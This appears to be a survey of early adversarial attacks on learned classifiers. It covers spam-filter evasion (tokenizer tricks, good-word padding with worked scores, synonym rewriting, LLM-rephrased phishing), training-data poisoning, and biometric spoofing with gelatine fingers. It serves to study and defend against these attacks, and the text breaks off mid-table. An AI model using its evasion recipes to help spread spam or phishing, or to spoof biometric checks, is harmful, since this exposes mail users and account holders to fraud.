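# Attacks on Spam Filters, Biometrics and Other Learned Classifiers Before Deep Learning

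## Learned classifiers and the engineers who expected them to be attacked

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail, a virus or a harmless file, the owner's finger or a stranger's. A learned classifier works out its rule from examples, whereas older programs followed rules that a person had written. From the mid-1990s, banks, mail providers and antivirus companies used learned classifiers to make security decisions. Spammers who wanted their mail delivered and thieves who wanted to use stolen cards therefore had a reason to make these classifiers fail.

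Attackers have two main ways to make a learned classifier fail. In evasion, they change an input until a trained classifier misclassifies it. In poisoning, they feed chosen examples to the learning program so that it produces a faulty classifier. Engineers saw both attacks on working systems years before 2013, when researchers found that very slight changes to a picture could fool deep neural networks, the many-layered programs used in modern image recognition.

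### From signatures to learning

Most detection in the 1990s involved no learning. Antivirus software searched files for signatures, fixed strings of bytes that analysts had found in known viruses. Spam blockers kept lists of bad senders and bad network addresses. In his 2021 lecture *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson described how attackers responded. Virus writers turned to polymorphism, in which each copy of a virus disguises its code differently, so that no single string matches every copy. Spammers began sending from hijacked accounts and computers, which were not on the blockers' lists.

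Signatures also required much labour. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1995), at IBM, reported in *Biologically inspired defenses against computer viruses* that human experts could barely keep pace with more than three new viruses a day. IBM's researchers trained a neural network, a program that adjusts numerical weights on its inputs until its outputs fit the examples, to recognise viruses nobody had yet analysed. They confined it to boot sector viruses, which infect the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Tesauro, Kephart and Sorkin (1996), in *Neural networks for computer virus recognition*, explained that they chose this type because it caused nearly 90% of incidents, despite making up only about 5% of known viruses. IBM shipped the network in its antivirus package to millions of PC users.

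The change came to email a few years later, and an essay did much to bring it about. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002), a programmer, described spending about six months writing rules by hand to recognise spam. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages. He then had a program count words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and reported that the resulting filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. These figures cover only Graham's mail, which the filter had also learned from, and he recommended that each person's filter learn from that person's own mail.

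Jason Rennie's mail program iFile had used the idea in 1996, before Graham did. Graham told an interviewer from USENIX, the computing association, that he had only found a variant that worked well and was easy to build.

Payment fraud detection also came to use learned classifiers. In *Taking Stock*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) describes how engineers usually build a fraud detector or a spam filter. They collect a lot of training data, write code to extract signals from it, and test which type of classifier works best. Anderson estimates that by the late 2000s a typical financial fraud engine extracted perhaps 50 signals from the stream of transactions. Its builders then tried every classifier in the free Weka library.

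Google avoided using machine learning in its search ranking for years. Amit Singhal, who ran search there from 2000 to 2016, thought it was too hard to tell which of a learned model's many inputs had produced a given result. According to Anderson, an engineer who caught a network of hijacked computers clicking on restaurants in Istanbul could change a few "if" statements more easily than retrain a classifier.

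### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Graham's filter is simple enough to follow by hand, and many later attacks exploit its arithmetic. For each word, the program divides the number of occurrences in spam by the number of spam messages; call the result b. It does the same for legitimate mail, which engineers call ham, but doubles the count first; call that g. Neither figure may exceed 1. The word's spam probability is then p = b / (b + g), and the program keeps it between .01 and .99. When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral .5 and combines them:

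P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

If P exceeds .9, the message goes to the spam folder. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, with the added pretence that words occur independently of one another, which is why statisticians call the method naive Bayes. Dividing P by 1 − P and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

log [P / (1 − P)] = log [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] + log [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] + … + log [p₁₅ / (1 − p₁₅)]

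The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. Each term on the right is a fixed weight for one word, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ham. Since p / (1 − p) equals b / g, the weight is the logarithm of how many times more often the word appears in spam than in ham. The general version of naive Bayes adds a constant for how common spam is overall, but Graham's version in effect treats spam and ham as equally common. A program that adds fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold is a linear classifier. Here the total is the score, and a probability of .9 corresponds to a threshold of log 9, or about 2.2.

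Graham's rule of using only the fifteen most informative words makes the filter slightly nonlinear, because a new word can displace an old one, but it does not protect the filter. One of his sample messages, a business proposition containing "madam" and "republic", had a spam probability of .9027, or a score of 2.23. Suppose its sender had added one word with a spam probability of .01. That word has a weight of −4.6 and displaces "valuable", which had contributed 1.5, so the score falls to −3.9 and the spam probability to about 2%. Such words became known as good words, and spammers searched for them.

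Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier flags as bad, and a false negative is a bad input that it lets through. Raising a spam filter's threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate message was ten times worse than receiving a spam, so he doubled the ham counts. He also noticed that false positives grow more dangerous as filters improve, because users stop checking what the filter caught. He did not think the exact threshold mattered much, since few messages scored near the middle, but the senders of those messages had not yet tuned them against his filter.

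Biometric systems use scores and thresholds too. At enrolment, a sensor takes a sample of a trait, say an image of a fingerprint, and software reduces it to a template, a compact record of features such as the points where ridges end or fork. When someone later presents a finger, the system extracts the same kinds of features, compares them with the template and computes a match score. It accepts the person if the score clears the threshold. Two impressions of one finger never agree exactly, because skin stretches and pressure varies, so the system can't require an exact match as a password check does, and an impostor can exploit that tolerance. Engineers measure the false accept rate, the share of impostors' attempts that succeed, and the false reject rate, the share of genuine attempts that fail. A stricter threshold lowers the false accept rate and raises the false reject rate. A false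 accept corresponds to a false negative in a spam filter, because both let a bad input through.

### Why ordinary machine learning did not plan for enemies

Statistical learning programs commonly choose a classifier by solving a minimisation problem. In the notation of Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis, the program looks for the classifier f that makes this quantity smallest:

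Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over the training examples, each an input x with its true label y. The loss ℓ penalises wrong answers. The term ρ penalises complicated classifiers, which tend to memorise their examples, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. The expression includes none of the inputs that the classifier will receive in use. Designers instead assume that training data and later data come from the same probability distribution, which Barreno calls the stationarity assumption. If so, a classifier that does well on the training examples should do about as well on new ones.

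Builders of classifiers usually assumed that future data would come from the same distribution as the training data, which is reasonable for many tasks. Someone who writes a seven on an envelope wants the sorting machine to read a seven. But a spammer who finds that a word is getting his messages blocked stops using it, so the classifier itself changes the distribution. Similarly, a false accept rate that engineers measured on strangers presenting their own fingers does not estimate how often a moulded copy of the right finger would pass. Some learning theorists had considered malice, including Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who worked out in 1993 how much deliberate error in its training examples a learner could tolerate, but people building classifiers did not usually start by assuming an attacker.

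Security engineers expected learned classifiers to be attacked. They begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Barreno's threat model assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, often knows something about the training data, and can usually produce any input he likes. It also allows for limits on the attacker, who may, for example, be able to get messages into the training data but not choose their labels. The assumption about knowledge follows a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883 and cryptographers adopted, that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy.

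Graham also asked how well spammers could get past his own filter if they knew exactly how it worked. He answered that they would have to make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, including the headers that record its route, and that they could not easily tune a message against thousands of filters, each trained on a different person's mail. His argument was good, but he had not tested it by trying to get past the filter himself.

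### A map of the attacks

By the mid-2000s, researchers had published attacks on spam filters, virus detectors and intrusion detectors (which watch a network or computer for break-ins), but they had no common way to compare the attacks. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, proposed a taxonomy that places every attack on three axes. Barreno developed the taxonomy further in his thesis.

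Influence describes which part of the system the attacker can affect. A causative attack, such as poisoning, changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished classifier. Security violation describes the kind of error the attacker wants. An integrity attack produces false negatives, so that bad inputs get in. An exploratory integrity attack is called evasion. An availability attack usually produces false positives, so that the classifier blocks legitimate traffic and its owner loses the use of the system. Specificity describes how broad the attack is. A targeted attack concerns one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack concerns any input from a wide class. Barreno treats the axes as matters of degree, especially specificity.

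His own worked examples involve intrusion detectors. For spam they would look like this:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | Teach the filter to pass one planned advertisement | Send spam to accounts the spammer controls and mark it "not spam", so that more spam passes everywhere |
| Causative availability | Send spam full of the words of a rival's expected message, so that the filter learns to block that message | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block much of the user's mail |
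| Exploratory integrity | Add good words to one advertisement until it passes | Try many advertisements and send whichever passes |
| Exploratory availability | Send obvious spam that appears to come from a chosen company, so that mail systems block the company | Do the same to any convenient innocent sender |

Anderson reports that spammers marked their own mail "not spam" at the large webmail companies, which had to build further statistical checks to catch them. The causative availability attacks came from researchers. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless.

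Barreno also describes the contest as a game, which shows why influence is the most important axis. In the exploratory version, the defender first chooses a learning procedure, and the attacker then chooses a procedure for producing inputs. The program trains on data the attacker has not touched, but the attacker's procedure can use both that data and the finished classifier to generate inputs. Each side is then scored according to the errors. In the causative version, the attacker also influences the training data and can therefore create weaknesses in the classifier as well as find them. The other two axes determine which errors harm the defender most, but do not change the order of moves.

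The taxonomy proved useful for finding gaps in the research. When Barreno sorted the published work into it, he found six papers on exploratory integrity attacks and one on exploratory availability attacks. He and his colleagues chose to attack SpamBayes through its training data partly because few people had studied that kind of attack.

The taxonomy has no axis for whether the attacker gets feedback, although this matters a good deal in practice. A passive attacker sends his spam without using any feedback, while an active one watches how the classifier responds and adjusts. In a query attack, he sends it inputs to learn where its boundary lies. Barreno calls this probing and treats it as one technique among exploratory attacks. The axes also don't cover theft of information. Anderson's 2020 list of attacks includes copying a model by querying it and recovering private records from its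 training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a later paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues with several of the same authors, combines a taxonomy with a discussion of what limits attackers in particular applications. The US standards body NIST published a current taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, in 2025.

### Ross Anderson and three neighbouring fields

Much of the early work on deceiving detectors developed outside machine learning, in fields that Ross Anderson (1956–2024) helped to start. Stajano (2025), in *Rossfest Festschrift in memory of Ross Anderson*, traces Anderson's outlook to the banks where he worked on cash machines before his doctorate. In 1994 Anderson became an expert witness for John Munden, a police constable who had been convicted of attempted fraud after complaining of withdrawals he did not recognise. The bank maintained that its computers could not be at fault and would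 not let the defence examine them, so the appeal judge threw out the computer evidence, and Munden went free in 1996. Anderson concluded that anyone designing a system to provide evidence should expect a hostile expert to examine it in detail.

Anderson also had a gift for bringing people together. In 1996, during a six-month research programme at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, he launched a workshop on information hiding, the study of watermarks (hidden marks in a picture or recording) and of secret messages inside innocent files. A watermark detector is a classifier because it decides whether a mark is present, and people who copy films have a reason to attack it. In 2002 he and the economist Hal Varian held the first workshop on the economics of information security at Berkeley, which dealt with incentives. Anderson wrote in his *Curriculum Vitae* that you can expect trouble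 if Alice guards a system and Bob pays when it fails. In 2008 he organised a workshop on security and human behaviour at MIT with Bruce Schneier, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein. It brought together psychologists, anthropologists, philosophers and a deliberately limited number of computer scientists. Stajano was Anderson's student and writes as an admirer, but he names the people who shared the work.

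Each of these workshops dealt with something a spam filter's designer needs to know, though none was about machine learning. Researchers in information hiding had a decade of practice in attacking detectors. Economics explains which attacks are worth a spammer's money, and psychology is relevant to the users whose clicks on "report spam" provide the filter's labels.

Researchers still dispute when the study of attacks on learned systems began, and Anderson dated it early. In the abstract for *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, an Edinburgh seminar, he wrote in June 2021 that neural networks had drawn many people into the field who were "unfamiliar with this history", and that nobody should be surprised if their products were insecure (Anderson, 2021). He himself made mistakes about the history in his slides for the talk, where he dated Graham's essay to 2003 and wrote that IBM's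 researchers could not yet make neural-network virus detection work in 1996, although Kephart and colleagues had reported it in a commercial product in 1995.

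## Disguising spam as legitimate mail

Spammers began disguising their mail within months of Graham's essay. In the easiest method, the spammer guesses what filters look for, changes the message and sends it to everybody, without using any feedback from the filter. According to Graham's *So Far, So Good* (2003), a spammer can only reduce the number of incriminating words the filter detects or add innocent words to outweigh them.

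### Hiding words from the tokenizer

A statistical filter first uses a program called a tokenizer to split a message's raw text, including the headers and formatting code, into tokens. Most tokens are words, but some are numbers or parts of web addresses. The filter then looks up a weight for each token and adds the weights together. If the tokenizer produces something other than "mortgage" from text that a person still reads as "mortgage", the filter leaves the heavy weight for "mortgage" out of the sum.

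*The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) lists eleven tricks that John Graham-Cumming found in spam while improving POPFile, his free mail filter. In the crudest, spammers put spaces or asterisks between the letters of a word, or replaced letters with digits and accented characters. Others exploited HTML, the formatting language of web pages, which many mail programs also display. A spammer could split "millionaire" with an HTML comment. Mail programs don't display comments, so the reader saw the whole word while a simple tokenizer produced "milli" and "onaire". Some spammers wrote random words in white on a white background. One message had a long news report about Iraq inside a bogus HTML tag, which browsers ignore but a carelessly written tokenizer treats as text. Another stored its text column by column in a table, with up to three letters at a time, so it made sense only when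 the mail program displayed the columns side by side.

These tricks depend on the tokenizer extracting different text from what the reader sees, so filter writers made tokenizers behave more like mail programs. POPFile stripped out comments, rejoined spaced letters, compared text and background colours, and converted disguised web addresses to a standard form. Graham-Cumming concluded that parsing mail was the hard part of building a Bayesian filter. In January 2003 he still had no good way to handle messages that used Javascript to display their text when opened.

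Filters that learn had another defence: ordinary correspondents don't write "V1agra", so the disguise soon becomes evidence of spam. In Graham's filter "Viagra" had a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" one of .9998. These correspond to weights of 4.2 and 8.5 in the log-odds sum, so the misspelling about doubled the word's contribution. Graham noted that the gap would be smaller for most people, because he corresponded about spam and "Viagra" often appeared in his legitimate mail. A misspelling helps only the first spammers to use it. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, described filters that removed stray punctuation and bogus tags before scanning and also counted their presence against the message. Designers still plan for such tricks. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) proposes a detector that corrects spelling and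 splits run-together words before classifying a message.

A spammer can also put the whole text into a picture, which leaves the tokenizer no words. Graham-Cumming's list of January 2003 already included a message made of two linked pictures, though historians of spam often date the trick to about 2005. At that time the pictures usually sat on a web server, and filters could treat the server's address as a token. Graham found that such addresses helped identify spam. A picture enclosed in the message has no such address. In 2007, *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, by Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, still described text in images as a common way around text-based filters, which usually ignored images.

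### Adding good words

Attacks on the statistics leave the bad words in the message and try to outweigh them. The sum below uses word probabilities that Graham published for his own filter in 2002 and 2003, converted into weights. Suppose a mortgage advertisement contains only three words that affect its score, and its sender adds five more.

| Word | Spam probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| mortgage | .9995 | +7.60 |
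| lenders | .9862 | +4.27 |
| refinance | .9612 | +3.21 |
| **Score before the attack** | | **15.08** |
| example | .0336 | −3.36 |
| programming | .0521 | −2.90 |
| I'm | .0554 | −2.84 |
| examples | .0797 | −2.45 |
| hi | .1165 | −2.03 |
| **Score after the attack** | | **1.50** |

The advertisement now passes because its score is below the threshold of 2.2, which gives it a spam probability of about 82%. Graham's filter considers up to fifteen words, so it counts all eight. A real message would also have headers, which would add their own weights. The sender would also have to know that "programming" is a good word for this recipient.

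Spammers at first added words picked at random from a dictionary. Graham saw little effect, because most of these words had never appeared in his spam or his legitimate mail and so counted as roughly neutral. He also saw spam with passages from books or news articles attached, which worked no better because the passages didn't resemble his mail.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much better an informed guess would do. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 2004, which volunteer users had labeled as spam or legitimate. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages sent to different users in the first week of that month. One filter used naive Bayes, which sets each word's weight separately. The other used maximum entropy, also known as logistic regression, which adjusts all the weights together to fit the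 labels. With both filters set to wrongly block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam.

A false positive rate of 10% would be intolerable in practice. Lowd and Meek attributed part of that rate to users who had labelled messages wrongly. They also tried a rate of 5%, which made the filters easier to attack. This is to be expected, because a filter that blocks less legitimate mail has a higher threshold, so a blocked spam message needs a smaller drop in its score to get through.

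To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled each one's weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam past the filter, which would take 100 words with a weight of −0.01 each. They then drew up the kinds of word lists that a spammer could make without access to either filter, and used the typical weight of the words on each list to estimate how many he would need. They did not send altered messages in this part of the study, and some of the estimates exceed the number of words on the list.

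Adding dictionary words tended to make spam easier to detect. Their average weight was positive, so 132 of them would have moved the median spam one unit further above the naive Bayes threshold. By 2004 most email was spam and much of it already contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to appear in spam than in legitimate mail.

Two other methods did lower the score. The simpler one used the most common words in a collection of ordinary English. The better one, which Lowd and Meek called the frequency ratio attack, ranked words by how much more often they occurred in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. The table shows the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter.

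| Source of ordinary English | Common words: naive Bayes | Common words: maximum entropy | Frequency ratio: naive Bayes | Frequency ratio: maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 1987 | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written British English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken British English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussions, 1992 | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Adding 112 or 149 words lengthens an advertisement by only a paragraph, while adding a thousand makes it very long. The frequency ratio works well against naive Bayes because the filter sets its weights with nearly the same calculation, using users' mail instead of public text. The ratio predicts maximum entropy weights less well because they also depend on which other words often appear in the same messages. The best source of words against one filter was the worst against the other, and a spammer without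 feedback would not know which filter he faced. In a talk, the developers of SpamAssassin (2004), an open-source filter, had recommended words close to conversational English as effective. Lowd and Meek found that this held for maximum entropy, where words from Usenet and speech worked better than words from edited prose, but they found the reverse for naive Bayes.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, but its weights were easier to exploit. The strongest good word in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of −0.13, compared with −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, where two words of about that strength would have gotten the median spam through. A spammer who has to guess is unlikely to find those words, and naive Bayes was a slightly easier target for him. If he can send test messages, he can find the strongest words directly, and the maximum entropy filter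 becomes the easier target.

### The dispute over SpamBayes

*On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) tested good words on a real message against two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, and its result started an argument. The message was a very short advertisement for a spyware remover, consisting of a sender, a subject line, one sentence and a link. Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 random words to it, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. In one series the words came from a dictionary, and in the other they came from a list of common English words with the "spammy" ones removed.

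SpamBayes can classify a message as "spam", "ham" or "unsure". With 50 common words added, it classified 984 of the 1,000 versions as unsure. With 100 it classified 943 as ham, and with 200 it passed all of them. Dictionary words also worked, but it took about four times as many. CRM114 passed no messages in either series, and common words raised its median spam score. CRM114 uses sequences of words as well as single words, and Wittel and Wu suggested that some chance sequences of common words counted as signs of spam.

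The SpamBayes developers found the result hard to believe. One correspondent on their mailing list pointed out that common words should have probabilities between .4 and .6, and that SpamBayes mostly ignores words in that range. In a message to the same list, *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Meyer (2004) raised four more objections. The test message had only two header lines, so the filter lacked much of its usual evidence. Wittel and Wu had taken their spam and ham from different public collections. They seemed to have trained SpamBayes on every message, which Meyer thought a poor method for this type of spam. They had also edited the word list, so it reflected which words they considered neutral or good.

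The objection about headers has some support in Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering*, which gave "free" a spam probability of 98% in a subject line and only 65% in the body of a message. Mixing collections can also mislead because, if all the ham comes from one group of people and all the spam from somewhere else, the filter learns the differences between the two collections as well as those between spam and ham.

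Meyer then reran the experiment, and at first the filter did worse than it had for Wittel and Wu. Trained on public collections like theirs, SpamBayes called 858 of 1,000 versions of the message unsure with 10 added words, and classed 781 as ham with 100. Meyer noted that the unaltered message scored only .93 on his filter, so a small change could stop it being classed as spam. This doesn't explain the original result, because the same message had scored 1.0 in that experiment. When he trained SpamBayes on his own mail instead, it classed none of 21,000 disguised messages as ham, across three training methods and seven lengths of word list. It did call many unsure, up to 903 out of 1,000, and a user would have had to check those by hand.

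Wittel and Wu's success depended heavily on the mail the filter had learned from. Meyer's rerun covers one man's mail and one advertisement, and he had an interest in the outcome. But he published his script and the results that were unfavorable to him.

### Personal vocabulary and retraining

Meyer's second result supports Graham's argument that spammers could not easily tune a message against thousands of personal filters. In 2002 Graham observed that he received a lot of mail containing "Lisp", the name of a programming language, but no spam containing it, so the word acted as a kind of password for reaching him. One of the rare spams that got past his filter happened to mention Perl, Python, scripting and Morris, a friend's name. He thought almost anybody else's filter would have caught it.

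Jeremy Bowers disagreed in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, an essay written before such filters were in wide use. He argued that filter designers were fighting spammers rather than spam, and that spammers would train their own filters on the many publicly available messages and send only what passed. In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two*, he answered the objection that every user's filter is different by arguing that a spammer could aim at an average of many people's filters. He predicted that Bayesian filters would stop working within a year of wide deployment. This did not happen. In 2006, POPFile's users were still reporting that it missed less than 1% of spam on average.

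Bowers was closer to the truth about the average filter. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) searched an unrelated collection of email for the 1,000 most common English words. They found 982, which made up 43% of all the words used. People's vocabularies differ mostly in the rarer words. The paper was mainly about an attack on training, but Stern and colleagues also suggested that a filter should trust a word more the harder it would be for a stranger to guess that the user uses it. Names familiar to the user would keep their full weight, while the weights of common words would shrink towards zero.

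Most spam filters count a word once per message or use only the most telling words, but POPFile used every word and counted every repetition, so a spammer could disguise a message by repeating one word. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) looked at the 100 most common English words that POPFile did not already ignore, and found that between 50% and 80% of them counted as evidence of ham for long-time users. They took a pharmacy advertisement that POPFile had correctly blocked and added "one" to it 1,000 times. The word was almost neutral, with a ham probability of .536 against .464 for spam, which gives it a weight of −0.14. The advertisement started with a score of about +8.7, and the thousand copies added about −143. By this arithmetic, 61 copies would have been enough to bring the score below zero, which favours ham. The attack required no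 knowledge of the recipient, and a limit on how often the filter counts one word would have stopped it.

Personal filters also require users to label enough mail. Hotmail's volunteers each labelled too few messages, so Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everyone, which gave up Graham's protection and some accuracy. In the message *OT*, Peters (2003), one of the people behind SpamBayes, reported that a single filter for a varied group of users was measurably much less effective. The figures of 112 and 149 words therefore describe a large provider's shared filter. A personal filter trained on plenty of its owner's mail would probably be harder to beat by guessing.

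Retraining protects shared filters too. If spammers overuse a good word, its spam weight rises when the filter is next retrained. Lowd and Meek tested this with word lists obtained by querying the filters, which are stronger than any guessed list. They added words from a list of 1,000 to each spam until it passed, or gave up after 100. Naive Bayes then blocked 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the list, and maximum entropy blocked almost none. They retrained both filters with 5,000 additional messages, including spam that contained the attack words, and duplicated these messages to give them extra weight. On a fresh set of messages, the retrained filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Lowd and Meek did not let the spammer look for new words afterwards, and wrote that they assumed, "and hope!", that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists. Retraining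 on attack messages can also make a filter treat users' ordinary vocabulary as evidence of spam.

### Rewriting the message

Long lists of unrelated words are conspicuous, and some filters looked for them. Graham thought the only approach likely to succeed was to rewrite the advertisement in less spammy language, but he didn't expect spammers to manage it. A mortgage advertisement can hardly avoid the word "mortgage", and the software that spammers bought could insert or misspell words but could not rewrite a sales pitch. He wrote in 2003, "It would take AI to do that." Most of the 0.3% of spam that his filter missed was a bland sentence and a link to a website that contained the sales pitch.

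Karlberger and colleagues automated part of the rewriting in 2007 by replacing suspicious words with synonyms. This requires the recipients' filters to distrust roughly the same words, and for those to stay the same for long enough to be useful. They checked three archives of spam from 2006 and found that about 80% of one month's 100 commonest tokens were also among the 100 commonest of another month. Their program then worked in steps:

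1. It looked up each word's spam probability in a copy of SpamAssassin that they had trained on about 30,000 messages, and marked the words above a limit, usually 60%.
2. It worked out each marked word's part of speech and, where it could, which of the word's meanings was intended.
3. It searched WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, for synonyms or more general terms with a lower spam probability.
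4. It substituted either the candidate with the lowest probability or a random one, so that copies of the same advertisement would differ.

Karlberger and colleagues ran 100 spam messages from May 2007 through three filters before and after replacing words with synonyms. DSPAM, which relied mainly on its Bayesian classifier, passed 25 of the originals and 53 of the rewritten messages. The number passed rose from 25 to 31 for SpamAssassin and from 15 to 23 for Gmail. Many originals may have passed because the researchers had removed all the headers except the subject line, so the increases are more informative than the totals. SpamAssassin held up better because it also checked links, which the synonyms left unchanged, against lists of known spam sites. A single bad link could score 10 points, and 5 were enough to block a message.

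The program's English was poor. It changed "link" to "nexus" and "go" to "locomote", and an advertisement for a slimming product promised "weight passing results". It found no synonym for 23% of the marked words, and brand names such as Viagra have none. Karlberger and colleagues suggested that a person could choose the versions that sounded natural, but this would require some of the work that the program was meant to save.

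Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fluently reword a message. Lowd and Meek mentioned in 2005 that a language model might turn a list of good words into plausible sentences. Recent tests mostly use phishing, mail meant to trick the recipient into clicking a link or giving up a password. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work in which rephrasing by a language model substantially reduced detection by Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial product Proofpoint.

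Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran a broader comparison of ten detectors, five from universities and five from industry, without retraining them. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Nine did worse on text from language models than on human text. SecureNet, the best detector on human text, fell from .78 to .53. SpamAssassin, still in use two decades after these early attacks, fell from .45 to .31. SpamAssassin's scores on three sets of phishing rewritten by language models ranged from .23 to .43, so the method of rewriting mattered a good deal. Since the human and machine texts came from different public collections, some of the decline may reflect the collections, as it did in Wittel and Wu's experiment.

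In looking for the reason, Chen and colleagues found that human-written phishing scored higher than legitimate human-written mail on persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority. Most of that difference disappeared in mail from language models, largely because the models made legitimate messages more persuasive too, often increasing their scores more than those of phishing messages.

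## Fooling biometric sensors with fakes and imitations

In a presentation attack, an attacker shows a biometric sensor an artefact, such as a moulded finger, or an imitation, such as a forged signature. This is a kind of evasion, because the attacker changes only the input, not the software or the stored template. Spam only has to resemble legitimate mail in general, but a fake fingerprint has to match one enrolled person's. The attacker often knows what to copy, since people leave fingerprints on glasses and show their faces in public.

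### Eight places to attack

In the IBM report *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics*, Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001) saw biometrics as an improvement on passwords, which an onlooker can learn and a user can share. They worried most about unattended, remote uses such as online shopping. Othman, a scientist at the biometrics company Veridium, traces the usual list of attacks to another 2001 IBM paper, *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*. The list gives eight points where an attacker could interfere as a sample moves through the system.

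| Point | What the attacker does | What he needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor | Presents a fake or an imitation | A copy of the trait, or skill |
| 2. Link from sensor to feature extractor | Replays a recorded signal | Access to the cable or driver |
| 3. Feature extractor | Makes it output features he has chosen | Control of the software |
| 4. Link from extractor to matcher | Substitutes forged features | Access to the data in transit |
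| 5. Matcher | Makes it report a high match score | Control of the software |
| 6. Template store | Adds, changes or swaps a template | Access to the database |
| 7. Link from store to matcher | Alters a template on its way | Access to the data in transit |
| 8. Decision | Turns a rejection into an acceptance | Control of the output |

Roberts (2006), in *Biometric Attack Vectors And Defences*, called the scheme "Ratha's Framework", and later writers have divided the system into as many as fifteen points. Ratha's points 2 to 8 are ordinary computer security problems, and encryption, access rights and software checks all help with them. These measures don't help at point 1, where a fake is presented to the sensor, because an encrypted link also protects the image of a silicone finger.

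The German computer magazine c't tested eleven biometric products for personal computers, and eWeek's *Body Check* (2002) is an English reprint of its report. The testers recorded the data that a Siemens fingerprint mouse sent over its USB cable and reconstructed an image of the fingerprint from it. They said a small device could then replace the scanner and play back the recording, though they did not report building one. To prevent this, they recommended a challenge-response procedure in which the scanner and the computer prove their identities to each other before exchanging encrypted data. This procedure does not detect a false finger placed on the genuine scanner, because it checks only the identities of the devices.

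The magazine also described an attack on the template store. A bank employee with administrator's rights secretly adds a template of his own fingerprint under a customer's name, and uses it years after leaving the bank. He needs no fake because the system accepts his real finger as the customer's. Two related attacks also require no physical fake. If a system reveals its match scores, an attacker can adjust a synthetic face or fingerprint until it passes. If a system updates its templates from accepted samples, he can gradually poison them.

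### Fingers of gelatine and silicone

In 2000 Ton van der Putte and Jeroen Keuning published *Biometrical Fingerprint Recognition: Don't Get Your Fingers Burnt*, a paper on the weaknesses of fingerprint verification. By 2003 they were saying that anyone could make a dummy finger in 10 to 15 minutes with materials from a DIY shop and use it to fool a fingerprint sensor. They wanted limits on the use of these sensors until manufacturers could tell a live finger from a dummy.

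Tsutomu Matsumoto's group at Yokohama National University made the problem famous in 2002. In slides for a talk that May, Matsumoto (2002) argued that biometric systems should be assessed for security against fraud as well as accuracy, and that outsiders should carry out this "adversarial analysis". His group made fake fingers out of gelatine, some from a mould of the owner's finger and others from a latent print, the mark a finger leaves on a surface such as glass. The fakes fooled 11 different commercial fingerprint readers. Those made from latent prints were more worrying, because a thief can obtain such a print without the owner's help or knowledge.

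The security writer Bruce Schneier, who first publicised the study in his newsletter, stressed that the ingredients cost $10 and that a home kitchen was enough. Manufacturers disputed how easy the attack was. In a news story circulated by the Information Security News mailing list, Vance Bjorn of the fingerprint company Digital Persona said that the result was no great surprise, but that Matsumoto had documented "a fairly elaborate process which worked in a lab environment" and that manufacturers had many countermeasures available. A clear latent print from the right finger is harder to get in practice than in a laboratory, but Bjorn conceded that the fingerprint readers on sale accepted the fakes.

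The c't testers worked more roughly than Matsumoto and covered more kinds of sensor. This is what got past each kind:

| Sensor | Products | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitive fingerprint | 4 | The last user's print, still on the sensor; prints lifted on adhesive film |
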